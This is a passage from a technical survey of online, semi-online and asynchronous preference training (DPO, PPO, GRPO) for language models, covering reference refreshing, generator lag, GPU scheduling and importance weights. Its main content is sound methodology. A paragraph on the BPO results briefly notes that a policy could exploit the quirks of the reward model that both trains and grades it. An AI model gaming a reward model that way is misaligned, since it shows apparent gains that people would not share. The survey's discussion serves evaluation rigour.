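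A third problem was a loss of variety. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and when it is low the model writes nearly the same thing every time. On math, entropy fell sharply in every run except offline DPO. Offline DPO may be an exception only because entropy was measured on the generator's responses, and the generator never changes in an offline run. Low variety is especially a problem for fresh sampling, because DPO on math needs a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and a model that always gives the same answer produces only one of them. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss, at several strengths, didn't reliably keep entropy stable. Instruction following lost less variety, perhaps because its scores are gradual instead of right or wrong.

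Some DPO runs also diverged suddenly. The remedy that helped was a change to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical size, so for a steady gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$ the step is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is usually tiny. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ still produces 99% of a full step. Late in DPO training, when the policy has learned most pairs and the true gradients are close to zero, such steps can be mostly noise. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the same gradient produces about 1% of a full step, while a gradient of 0.01 still produces 99%. Training gets slower, but a higher learning rate or looser limits on gradient size can compensate.

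The math runs used the larger $\epsilon$. The instruction-following runs kept $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, including at $s = 100$, where training failed, so a longer interval might work with the larger $\epsilon$.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, and a common fix is to add a term to the loss that directly raises it. This term didn't help in the online and semi-online math runs, where the preferred responses hadn't lost much probability.

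### One extra labeling phase

Xu and colleagues studied how often to update the model because human labelers, unlike a reward model, can't practically score responses after every update. They kept the total number of labels fixed and asked how many separate phases it takes to get the benefit of fresh data.

Their method, BPO, repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current policy to the generator.
2. Have the generator write two responses to each of a new batch of prompts, and label the better one.
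3. Train the policy on these pairs for $T/F$ updates, using each pair once and the generator's weights as the reference model.

One-phase training is ordinary offline DPO on responses from the starting model. In two-phase training, labelers judge half of the pairs before training and the other half at the midpoint. Both setups used roughly 10,000 pairs in total.

The policy was Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, and a reward model stood in for human labelers. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and responding to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The table shows the percentage of the model's responses that beat the dataset's reference text, averaged over three training runs.

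| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| BPO, two phases | 80.2 | 89.1 | not tested |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | 77.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Online BPO | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.7 |

One extra phase raised the win rate by 8.2 points on summaries and 6.9 on helpfulness, with no additional labels. On summaries, this beat online DPO with a fixed reference model, even though online DPO collected new labels at every update. Adding more phases tended to improve results further.

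The helpfulness gain is less certain than it looks because one low score pulls down the offline average. The three offline runs scored 84.8, 85.8 and 76.0. The gain over the median run, rather than the average, is about 4 points.

An extra phase of BPO also brings both newer responses and a newer reference model, and the researchers didn't test two phases with a fixed reference. The online runs do separate the two effects. Fresh data accounts for most of the benefit on helpfulness and harmlessness, while the reference model matters more for summaries. Replacing stored pairs with fresh ones gained 5.2 points on summaries, 8.4 on helpfulness and 19.4 on harmlessness. Refreshing the reference model as well gained another 12.3, 2.9 and 0.8 points, respectively.

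A bigger concern is that the same reward model labeled the training pairs and decided the final win rates, so a policy that exploits that model's quirks would appear to keep improving. Refreshing the reference model adds to this concern because it lets the policy move further from where it started, which the usual KL penalty is meant to limit. The experiments show that BPO is good at scoring well under a given reward model, but they leave open whether people would prefer its responses by a similar margin.

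### Which model should be the reference

Most online versions of DPO keep the starting model as the reference for the whole run. Xu and colleagues argue that the reference should be the generator, the model that wrote the responses. A batch of pairs mainly contains information about responses the generator is likely to write, so the labels remain a good guide if the policy stays close to the generator while it trains on the batch. The clipping in PPO is based on the same idea, known as a trust region.

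The strength of an update on one pair is proportional to $\sigma(-b)$, where $b$ is the bracket in the DPO loss. Right after the policy is copied to the reference, the two are identical, so $b = 0$ and $\sigma(-b) = 0.5$ for every pair. With a fixed reference, $b$ depends on all the training so far, so a newly written pair might already have $b = 3$. Its update would then be less than a tenth as strong ($\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$), even though the policy has never trained on that pair.

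In the extreme case, the model is refreshed at every update. The bracket is then always 0, all pairs count equally, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back toward the starting model. Only the step size limits how far the policy moves. This probably explains why online BPO was unstable at first and deteriorated early in training.

Xu and colleagues stabilized training with an ensemble built on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. They trained five sets of these matrices and merged them into one for use, so the final model is no slower. Every method in their comparison used the same five sets, which makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the results are for methods that include the ensemble. The ensemble improved ordinary online DPO too.

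Refreshing the reference more gradually, with a moving average of the policy's weights, didn't work. Each update moved the reference a small fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the policy. With $\tau$ between 0.0001 and 0.05 and a single set of LoRA matrices, training still deteriorated within the first 40 updates. With $\tau$ at 0.00001 or below, the reference hardly moved during the run, and the results were the same as with a fixed reference.

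Xu and colleagues tested whether a refreshed reference helps only because it is a better model than the starting one. They took a policy that BPO had already trained to a 91.5% win rate on summaries and used it as a fixed reference for a new online DPO run. The new run did clearly worse than BPO, so keeping the reference close to the generator was more useful than using a good but fixed one.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested reference refreshing on pairs of math solutions, again a different kind of task. DPO with a fixed reference reached an accuracy of 50%. Refreshing the reference every 2,000 updates raised this to 68%, every 1,000 or 500 to 71%, and every 200 to 73%. SimPO, a related loss with no reference model, reached 75%. They attribute the pattern to the factor $\sigma(-b)$, which shrinks the updates as the policy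 fits its training pairs better. A new reference restores the updates to half strength.

The accuracy here seems to be how often the policy gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one, rather than how often it solves a problem. This measure somewhat favors refreshing the reference. DPO with a fixed reference requires only a relative gain, which a policy can achieve while still giving the incorrect solution a higher probability. Each refresh requires a further gain on top of the last, which pushes the raw probabilities toward the right order. The advantage was far smaller when Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane measured written responses. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, SimPO beat DPO by an average of 1.2 points across three models. The lack of an anchor also had a drawback, as SimPO moved 82 times as far from the starting model as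 DPO did in one comparison.

They also derive a compromise. If a reference should be close to both the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_\theta$, the best choice under their measure is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(y)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives a fixed reference and $\alpha = 1$ gives the policy itself. This resembles the moving average that failed in BPO, although it mixes probabilities and the moving average mixes weights.

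The *Humanline* experiments by Liu and colleagues give more detail on timing. The table lists some of their runs alongside runs from Lanchantin and colleagues and from BPO.

| Source | Task and loss | Reference refreshed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Math, online DPO | Never | Prone to collapse into short responses |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Math, online DPO | Every update | Stable |
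| Xu and colleagues | Summaries, online DPO | Every update | Best result, but unstable without the ensemble |
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions, GRPO | Every 1 to 4 updates | Best result, with a steady decline at longer intervals |
| Liu and colleagues | Math, GRPO | Every update | Reward collapsed |
| Liu and colleagues | Math, GRPO | Every 12 to 24 updates | Matched online training |

No single interval works everywhere. Even in math, refreshing at every update kept one set of runs stable and ruined the other. The two sets used different losses and very different models (8 billion parameters against 1.5 billion), and Lanchantin and colleagues also used a larger $\epsilon$ in Adam. In general, refreshing more often allows faster learning but requires more protection against instability, through smaller steps, clipping or an ensemble.

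When the reference is copied also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues set the reference to the policy as it was just before the latest update, so the two are never quite identical when the next batch arrives. An earlier method copies the policy after the update, and it did much worse in their tests, even at its best interval of 1,024 updates. But the two methods also differed in how often they copied the policy, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap. On static data, refreshing the reference at every update roughly doubled the running time of GRPO.

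### Evidence from other models and tasks

Several later projects have adopted semi-online training, often because of Lanchantin and colleagues' result. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) cites that result as the reason for alternating between generation and DPO in protein design. *SVSR* (2026) renews its preference pairs at scheduled intervals when training a model to reason about images. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites search queries for a video platform, reports that its developers' experience agrees with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap. This suggests that the method is practical in quite different settings, but its adoption doesn't show how well it performs compared with online training.

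*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) divided the preference data for a model that handles images into three parts and updated the reference model between them. This worked better than a single stage of DPO. It fits the BPO result, where a small number of refreshes was also enough for an improvement.

Additional refreshes can also stop helping quickly. In *Near-Policy* (2026), one refresh halfway through a cycle of ten passes over the data improved the results by 1.59%. Two or more refreshes brought no further gain and sometimes a slight loss. The paper studies distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training.

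Theory suggests that the early refreshes help the most. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the policy depends on its weights in a simple, linear way. If all $n$ comparisons come from one fixed policy, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is larger when that policy covers good responses poorly. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons. But a first batch of about $C$ comparisons is enough to improve the policy. The improved policy writes better responses, which make the next batch more informative, and the error falls much faster from there. This supports using several batches of reasonable size, but gives little reason to refresh before a batch is large enough to improve the policy.

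Liu and colleagues came closest to replicating this on other models when they built a strong online version of DPO to compare with their own method. They collected new responses once every 1,024 prompts, or about every 32 updates, so the model that wrote the responses was on average around 15 updates behind. The offline data used the same prompts and reward model and had about the same number of training pairs. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 18.1% after offline DPO and 25.0% after this semi-online version. Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, the largest model in any of these comparisons, scored 48.6% or 56.6% after offline DPO, depending on which other model had written the responses, and 66.5% after the semi-online version.

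Liu and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that generating new responses at every update was slower and gave worse results than generating them every 32 updates. The worse results may have come from the reference model rather than the fresh responses, so they are not clear evidence against fully online training. Their version copies the policy to the reference model each time it collects new responses. Collecting at every update would presumably have meant refreshing the reference at every update too, which is the arrangement that made BPO unstable.

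## Generating and training at the same time

Like a long refresh interval, running the generator and the learner at the same time can cause lag. Many developers accept this lag because running them in turn leaves expensive GPUs idle.

### Taking turns and overlapping

In synchronous training, the generator starts on the next batch only after the learner has updated its weights. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that generating responses is the slow part. A model produces a response one token at a time, whereas a reward model usually processes the finished response in a single pass.

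If the generator and the learner have separate GPUs, each group of GPUs waits while the other works. Developers can instead use all the GPUs for both jobs in turn, but software built for training is slow at generating text. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated short responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Running both kinds of software on the same GPUs leaves less memory for training and is hard to maintain. The developers of one NVIDIA library that does this needed a month and a half to adopt new versions of its generation software, and another version came out the week they finished.

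Asynchronous training keeps the two groups of GPUs separate and lets both work all the time. While the learner trains on one batch, the generator writes the next. With one update per batch, the first few steps look like this:

| Step | Generator writes | Learner trains on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch 1, with version 0 | Nothing yet | – |
| 2 | Batch 2, with version 0 | Batch 1, producing version 1 | 0 |
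| 3 | Batch 3, with version 1 | Batch 2, producing version 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Batch 4, with version 2 | Batch 3, producing version 3 | 1 |

From the third step on, every batch comes from the previous version of the model. This schedule always has a lag of at least one update, because the learner changes the weights while the generator is producing responses.

### How much time overlap can save

Let $G$ be the time the generator needs for one batch and $T$ the time the learner needs to train on it. A synchronous step takes $G + T$. An asynchronous step takes only as long as the slower of the two jobs, so the gain in speed is

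$$\frac{G + T}{\max(G, T)} \le 2.$$

Overlap alone can therefore at most double the speed, and it does so only when the two jobs take equally long.

When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, each step took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training. Perfect overlap would have cut the step from 54 seconds to 33, making it 1.64 times as fast, but the generator would still have been idle for 12 seconds per step while training finished.

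More often, generation is slower than training. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe Alibaba's ROLL Flash training system in *Part II* and cite earlier measurements in which generation took over 70% of total training time. If generation takes 70 seconds and training takes 30, running them at the same time shortens the step from 100 seconds to 70, a speedup of 1.43 times. The learner is still idle for 40 of every 70 seconds.

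Overlap also slows both jobs down. In the chatbot run, generation rose from 21 to 26 seconds per step and training from 33 to 39, so the 233 steps took 151 minutes instead of the ideal 128. Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect this happened because their program ran both jobs as threads of one Python process, where threads partly block each other, and because sending new weights to the generator interrupted training.

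The formula assumes each job has its own GPUs from the start. If all GPUs can do both jobs equally well, dividing them between the jobs doesn't save time by itself. Suppose eight GPUs need 30 seconds to generate a batch and 30 seconds to train on it. If all eight do one job and then the other, a step takes 60 seconds. If four GPUs work on each job, each job takes 60 seconds instead of 30, so a step still takes 60 seconds even with perfect overlap.

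Lu, Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For $K$ GPUs and $N$ responses per step, let $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ be the average times to generate one response and to train on it once, and let $L$ be the longest time that any response can take. With the best division of the GPUs, the time per step is at most

$$\frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + L \;\;\text{(synchronous)}, \qquad \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1} \;\;\text{(asynchronous)},$$

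where $\alpha$ is the number of versions by which a response may be out of date. The first term, the actual work, is the same in both. Only the wait for the longest response shrinks. These are upper limits rather than predictions, but they explain why asynchronous training pays off most when a few responses are much longer than the rest.

### How much lag each loss tolerates

Before building an asynchronous system, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much lag would hurt performance. They used the TL;DR summarization task and, like Tang and colleagues, treated the judgments of a large "gold" model (here with 6.7 billion parameters) as the truth. They trained a much smaller reward model on the gold model's labels, then trained the policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, against the small reward model only. For the final score, the gold model compared the policy's summaries with human-written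 ones, so exploiting the small model's errors would not raise the score. They also tracked the policy's drift using the perplexity of its summaries under the starting model, which rises when the starting model gives those summaries a lower probability.

The researchers controlled the lag by varying the refresh interval, which they call $N$, from 1 to 64. At $N = 64$, the average lag is 31.5 updates, and a run of 256 updates has only four rounds of generation.

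With PPO, the win rate fell as $N$ rose, although $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. All the runs fell on the same curve of win rate against drift, so older data slowed PPO's progress along the curve but didn't change how much the model drifted to reach a given win rate. Longer runs might therefore have recovered some of the lost win rate.

The researchers then compared PPO with online DPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). Like GRPO, RLOO needs no value model, since it judges each response against others to the same prompt. PPO did best with fully fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much more performance than online DPO as the data aged, even though the researchers had added importance weights to RLOO. With slightly old data ($N = 4$), online DPO reached a higher win rate with less drift than the other two. At $N = 64$, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

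To test whether Online DPO did better only because it uses two responses to each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses and trained the policy to imitate the one with the higher score. This best-of-2 method also lost performance with older data, so they suggest that DPO holds up because it contrasts a better response with a worse one. The paper's appendix states that RLOO also used two responses, though the main text states that it used one. If the appendix is correct, the contrast can't be the full explanation, because RLOO with two responses also raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, much as DPO does, and it still degraded.

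Old data hurt larger policies less. At 410 million parameters, the online DPO runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift. At 2.8 billion, even the worst run, with $N = 64$, ended close to it. A larger reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but it didn't reduce the harm from old data, and the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at $N = 64$. The trend with policy size is encouraging for larger models, but these policies are all small by current standards, so it doesn't establish how much lag larger models can tolerate.

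### Equal quality in less time

The real asynchronous system had a lag of one update. On TL;DR, it matched synchronous training in win rate and drift at all three policy sizes, and it trained the largest model about 25% faster. The speed comparison mixes the effect of asynchrony with that of faster generation software, because the synchronous runs generated text with the slow training library on all four GPUs, while the asynchronous runs gave one GPU to vLLM.

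Two further experiments give a cleaner comparison because both schedules generated responses with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the others. The first used the chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 human-written demonstrations. GPT-4o compared responses to the same prompts, and a reward model trained on those comparisons guided online DPO. GPT-4o also judged the final models against human-written responses, and the win rate rose from 31.8% before preference training to 57.2% with either schedule.

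The second experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 1-billion-parameter model generated four solutions to each problem, a program checked the answers, and online DPO trained the model on the best and worst solutions.

| Task | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
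| Chatbot, win rate | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 (no unit given) | 142 (no unit given) | 1.62 times |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 1.69 times |

The paper describes the chatbot run as 38% faster and the math run as 68% faster, but the first figure is the time saved and the second is the increase in speed. This makes the two results look more different than they are.

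The chatbot's gain may also be smaller than the table suggests. The paper's appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes for the same runs, a ratio of 1.38, which also fits the description "38% faster" if read as an increase in speed. This lower ratio matches the timings of individual steps better, since 54 seconds divided by the 39 that training took in practice is also 1.38. A gain of 1.62 would require almost perfect overlap. With PPO, the same chatbot setup took 507 minutes synchronously and 446 asynchronously, a gain of 1.14. The win rates were again nearly equal, at 53.0% and 52.6%.

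On GSM8K, generation took 12.2 seconds per step and training took 12.8, close to the ideal balance. The synchronous step took 25.5 seconds, which perfect overlap would have nearly halved. The asynchronous step took 15.1 seconds, including about 2 seconds of overhead from running both jobs at once. The one-update version of the method was later added to an open-source training library, whose developers used it for the Tülu 3 models.

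### Using the remaining idle time

When generation and training take different amounts of time, one group of GPUs still waits. In experiments on TL;DR, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to use that time. If generation is slower, the learner can make more than one update on each mini-batch. Two or three updates raised the win rate for a given number of responses at 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but the policies drifted further from the starting model to reach the same win rate.

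For the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, training was slower than generation, so the generator sat idle half the time. The researchers used that time to generate four responses to each prompt instead of two, and trained online DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This roughly doubled the difference in reward within a pair. They could then halve both the learning rate and the number of updates and reach the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with synchronous training. The change also increased drift. The increase was smaller for larger models but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

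On TL;DR, the gold model's scores showed that the summaries were still good despite the extra drift. A developer without such a check would have more reason to worry about the drift.

### When a few responses take much longer

Asynchronous training has since become common. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares sixteen open-source libraries designed around it. Most of the recent systems are used for math, coding and tool use, where responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Their results are the best evidence on responses that are long and vary in length, but these tasks differ from preference training.

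Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, describe a system built at the Chinese company Meituan. At one point in a synchronous math run, the average response had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. If every response keeps its place on the GPU until the longest one finishes, those places are empty for

$$\frac{30{,}720 - 3{,}536}{30{,}720} \approx 88\%$$

of the time. Over the whole run, this estimate ranged from about 75% to 89%. It comes from response lengths rather than measurements of idle GPUs, but it does show the scale of the problem. Writing one batch ahead doesn't solve it, because each batch still takes as long as its longest response.

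A system could discard the responses that take too long. But long responses tend to belong to harder problems, so this would skew the training data toward easy ones. DORA instead keeps several versions of the policy running on the generator's GPUs:

1. The system starts more responses than it needs for one batch, using the newest version.
2. Training begins as soon as enough responses are complete.
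3. The unfinished responses continue under the version that started them and go into a later batch.
4. New prompts go mainly to the newest version, and the system moves GPUs away from old versions as they run out of work.

A response may be at most $K$ versions behind, which prevents the data from getting too old. The window of active versions moves forward only after the learner has received all responses from the oldest version. Without the reassignment of GPUs in the fourth step, generation took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous system.

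Hu and colleagues tested DORA on math with a 32-billion-parameter model and 128 GPUs. DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. With $K = 3$, its reward stayed close to the synchronous run's for 100 steps. A run that generated responses one batch ahead ended with a lower reward despite a tighter limit on lag, so lag alone can't explain the differences between these runs.

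The limit of 3 versions also allows a lag of about 50 updates, because the learner made 16 updates in each training step and sent out new weights only between steps. That fits the math results of Lanchantin and colleagues, where an average lag of that size did no visible harm.

If each new version changes the policy's probabilities by at most $\delta$, then $K$ versions change them by at most $K\delta$. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. The bound includes a penalty for old data that grows in proportion to $K\delta$. This is a theoretical reason to limit either the number of versions or the size of their changes, but the bound doesn't give a safe value of $K$ for a real model.

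Their attempt to show directly that old responses are harmless is less convincing. Fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one version old 55.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to harder problems, which take longer to answer and therefore appear more often among the old responses. When they grouped problems by difficulty, the gap nearly disappeared. But they defined difficulty by the share of correct answers, the same quantity they were comparing, so the gap within each group had to be small. Their stronger argument is that accuracy rose by only about 0.11 percentage points per step, so a policy three steps old should be only about 0.3 points less accurate. Even so, old responses may be less useful for training than equally accurate fresh ones, since an update also depends on how probable the response is under the current policy.

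Meituan also used DORA on 4,096 accelerators to train a model with roughly 500 billion parameters. Generation was 3.6 times as fast as in its synchronous system on math and tool use, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agentic tasks.

The limit on lag needed depends on the balance between generation and training. In ROLL Flash, $\alpha$ limits how many versions the policy may advance after a response starts. With 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, Lu, Liu and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ raised throughput by 28% over synchronous training and $\alpha = 2$ by 64%. Higher values brought no further gain, because by then the learner no longer had to wait for long responses. A limit of 2 was enough in most of their settings. On math, models trained with limits of 2 and 8 were about as accurate as those trained synchronously. The system was up to 2.72 times as fast on ALFWorld, a text-based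 simulation of household tasks, and 1.81 times as fast on software engineering.

### Responses written by several versions in turn

DORA needs enough GPUs to run several versions of the model at once. Other systems run only the newest version and switch to it in the middle of a response, so the first part of a long response comes from an older version than the last part. At each switch, the generator has to reprocess the response so far, which takes a lot of compute for long responses.

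Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system, used to train a model with 250 billion parameters. The system records which model version generated each token and counts a token as fresh if it is at most $s_{\max}$ versions old. The learner accepts a response only if its share of fresh tokens reaches a threshold $\rho$. It leaves the stale tokens in accepted responses out of the loss but keeps them as context for later tokens.

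For example, suppose that $s_{\max} = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and that three versions wrote a response of 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Written by | Age at version 16 | Age at version 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | Version 10 | 6 (stale) | 8 (stale) |
| 301–600 | Version 13 | 3 (fresh) | 5 (stale) |
| 601–1,000 | Version 15 | 1 (fresh) | 3 (fresh) |
| Share of fresh tokens | | 70% | 40% |

At version 16, the learner accepts the response and trains on the last 700 tokens. At version 18, it would reject the same response. A stricter rule that rejected any response with a stale token would waste much of the work of generating long responses.

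Asynchronous training can also favor short responses, especially at the start, because they finish first. The policy might then learn a false link between length and reward. Upstage's system therefore builds up a stock of responses before the first update. For each batch, it sorts the stock by length, divides it into groups and takes the oldest response from each group, before it becomes too stale to use.

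Masking old tokens is separate from importance weighting, which corrects for how much the tokens' probabilities have changed. Solar Open 2 uses both, and NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, a guide to the company's training library, marks importance weighting as required for training to converge.

Upstage used the asynchronous system for reinforcement learning on science and math, and then to train twelve specialist models that it merged into one. Four of the specialists covered instruction following, human preference, safety and knowing when not to answer, so Solar Open 2's training is closer to preference training than that of the other large systems described here. But Upstage doesn't report measurements of how much each rule contributes, or of whether the preference specialists tolerated lag as well as the math and coding ones.

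### Lag from writing and lag from waiting

A response can also get old after it is finished. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two sources of lag. Suppose that version $v_t$ wrote token $t$ of a response with $n$ tokens, that the learner had reached version $c$ when the response was finished, and that it trains on the response at version $j$. The average lag of the tokens is then

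$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(j - v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(c - v_t)}_{\text{while writing}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{while waiting}}.$$

If version 10 of the model wrote the first half of a response, version 12 wrote the second half, and the learner used the response at version 17, its tokens were 6 versions old on average. Writing added an average of 1 version to that lag, and waiting after the response was finished added 5.

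The staleness that comes from waiting is the easier part to avoid. When the generator is faster than the learner, finished responses pile up, and each update makes all of them one version older. In Li and colleagues' main math runs, the learner used the responses to 12 prompts per update. If responses to 96 prompts were already queued, a new response would wait about eight updates, and the queue would not make the learner any faster.

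To measure the effect of lag, Li and colleagues ran Stale-$k$ tests, in which the learner accepts only responses with a lag of at most $k$. They trained Qwen3-8B on math with the other settings unchanged. Larger values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k = 8$. Older data also slowed progress in the PPO result on TL;DR. The Stale-$k$ curves cover only the first 400 steps, so they can't show whether the runs would end up equal.

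The researchers' method, PACE, discards finished responses when too many accumulate. With 96 in stock and a target of 48, it aims to reject half of the responses that the learner checks, oldest first. Waiting time counts in full toward a response's age. Lag that builds up while the response is being written counts less if the newer weights still give the already written part nearly the same token probabilities. Without this reduction, the system would tend to discard long responses to hard problems.

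The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with and without code as a tool. Each score is the run's best within 300 updates.

| Training | Math (Qwen3-8B) | Math with code (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE, ranking by lag from writing only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE, ranking by total lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, full method | 41.3% | 47.9% |

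Unfiltered asynchronous training lost about 5 points on plain math and 16 with code, a much worse result than in the tests of DORA or ROLL Flash. One likely reason is that its setting of 8 limited the amount of unfinished and unused work, not the age of each response, so some responses could be more than eight versions old. On plain math, ranking responses only by the lag from writing them did no better than not filtering, which supports the emphasis on lag from waiting. With code, the same ranking recovered most of the loss, perhaps because any filtering keeps the stock of responses small.

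Filtering added little time. In a test on six GPUs, an update took 97.0 seconds with synchronous training, 26.2 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.2 with PACE. Overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed, but both asynchronous methods were more than three times as fast because synchronous training also had to wait for the longest response in every batch.

### Overlapping without lag

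Training and generation can also overlap within a single batch, which avoids lag altogether. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, use the fact that the learner can do most of its work before it changes the weights. The gradient for a batch is a sum over its responses, so the learner can start adding up their contributions as soon as the first responses arrive:

1. The system copies the current weights to the generator.
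2. The generator starts on all the prompts in the batch and passes on each result as soon as it is complete.
3. The learner computes the gradient for each result as it comes in, but leaves the weights unchanged.
4. After the last response, the learner makes a single update with the total.

Every response comes from the current model version, so the lag is 0. The order in which the responses arrive doesn't change the sum. The update is the same as in synchronous training, and the loss needs no correction.

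The time per step is again close to $\max(G, T)$, but only if the generator and the learner are both busy for most of the batch. The learner is idle until the first response is finished, and the generator is idle after the last one until the learner updates. A single very long response holds up the whole batch, the problem DORA was built to solve. Large batches help, and Lu and Luo used 32 prompts with 32 responses each in their first experiment.

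They tested the method only on math, with GRPO. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model 1.92 times as fast as their own synchronous system did, and a 7-billion-parameter model twice as fast. A 32-billion-parameter model trained 1.28 times as fast in one setup and 1.66 times as fast in another. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained 2.4 times as fast, but that asynchronous run also divided its GPUs differently, so not all of the speedup came from overlapping generation and training. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the synchronous runs and was higher about as often as it was lower.

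In the experiment with the smallest model, they also tried AReaL, a widely used asynchronous system that trains on older responses. Even with AReaL's limit on staleness set to 1, the model solved 68.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 77.6% with their method. They suggest the older data may be a cause, but the two systems also differ in their loss and software.

The method isn't specific to math. The DPO loss is also a sum over preference pairs, so the learner could process each pair as soon as the generator has finished all the responses to that prompt and the reward model has scored them. The method should suit preference training fairly well, since chat responses and summaries vary less in length than long mathematical reasoning.

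## Correcting the loss for older responses

Limits on lag keep the oldest responses out of training, but the learner still receives many responses from earlier versions of the policy. Developers can adjust the loss to account for this. Most adjustments start from the importance weight, which gives a response more influence if the current policy is more likely to write it than the earlier version was, and less if it is less likely.

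### Deriving the importance weight

PPO and GRPO need an average over responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The quantity to average, $f(y)$, is the advantage of response $y$ times the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose that an earlier version $\mu$ wrote the available responses. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y \mid x)$ gives an average that those responses can estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w(y)\, f(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

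For example, the earlier version might write responses A and B equally often, while the current policy writes A 80% of the time. A then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the old responses have an average reward of 0.5. With the weights, the average is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the current policy's average reward. This only works if the earlier version could write everything that the current policy can, because weights can't correct for responses that are missing from the data.

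The trouble is that the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the weight is too:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If every token in a 500-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$, and if every token has become 1% less likely, it is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. The first response counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. In real responses, some tokens become more likely and others less likely, so the changes partly cancel, but the weights still vary more as responses get longer.

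Many systems therefore give each token its own ratio $\rho_t$ instead of the product. This prevents the explosion, but it corrects only for the choice of that token. The text before and after it still comes from the earlier version.

### Effective sample size

When a few weights are very large, a batch contains less information than its size suggests. The effective sample size of $B$ responses measures this:

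$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i^2}.$$

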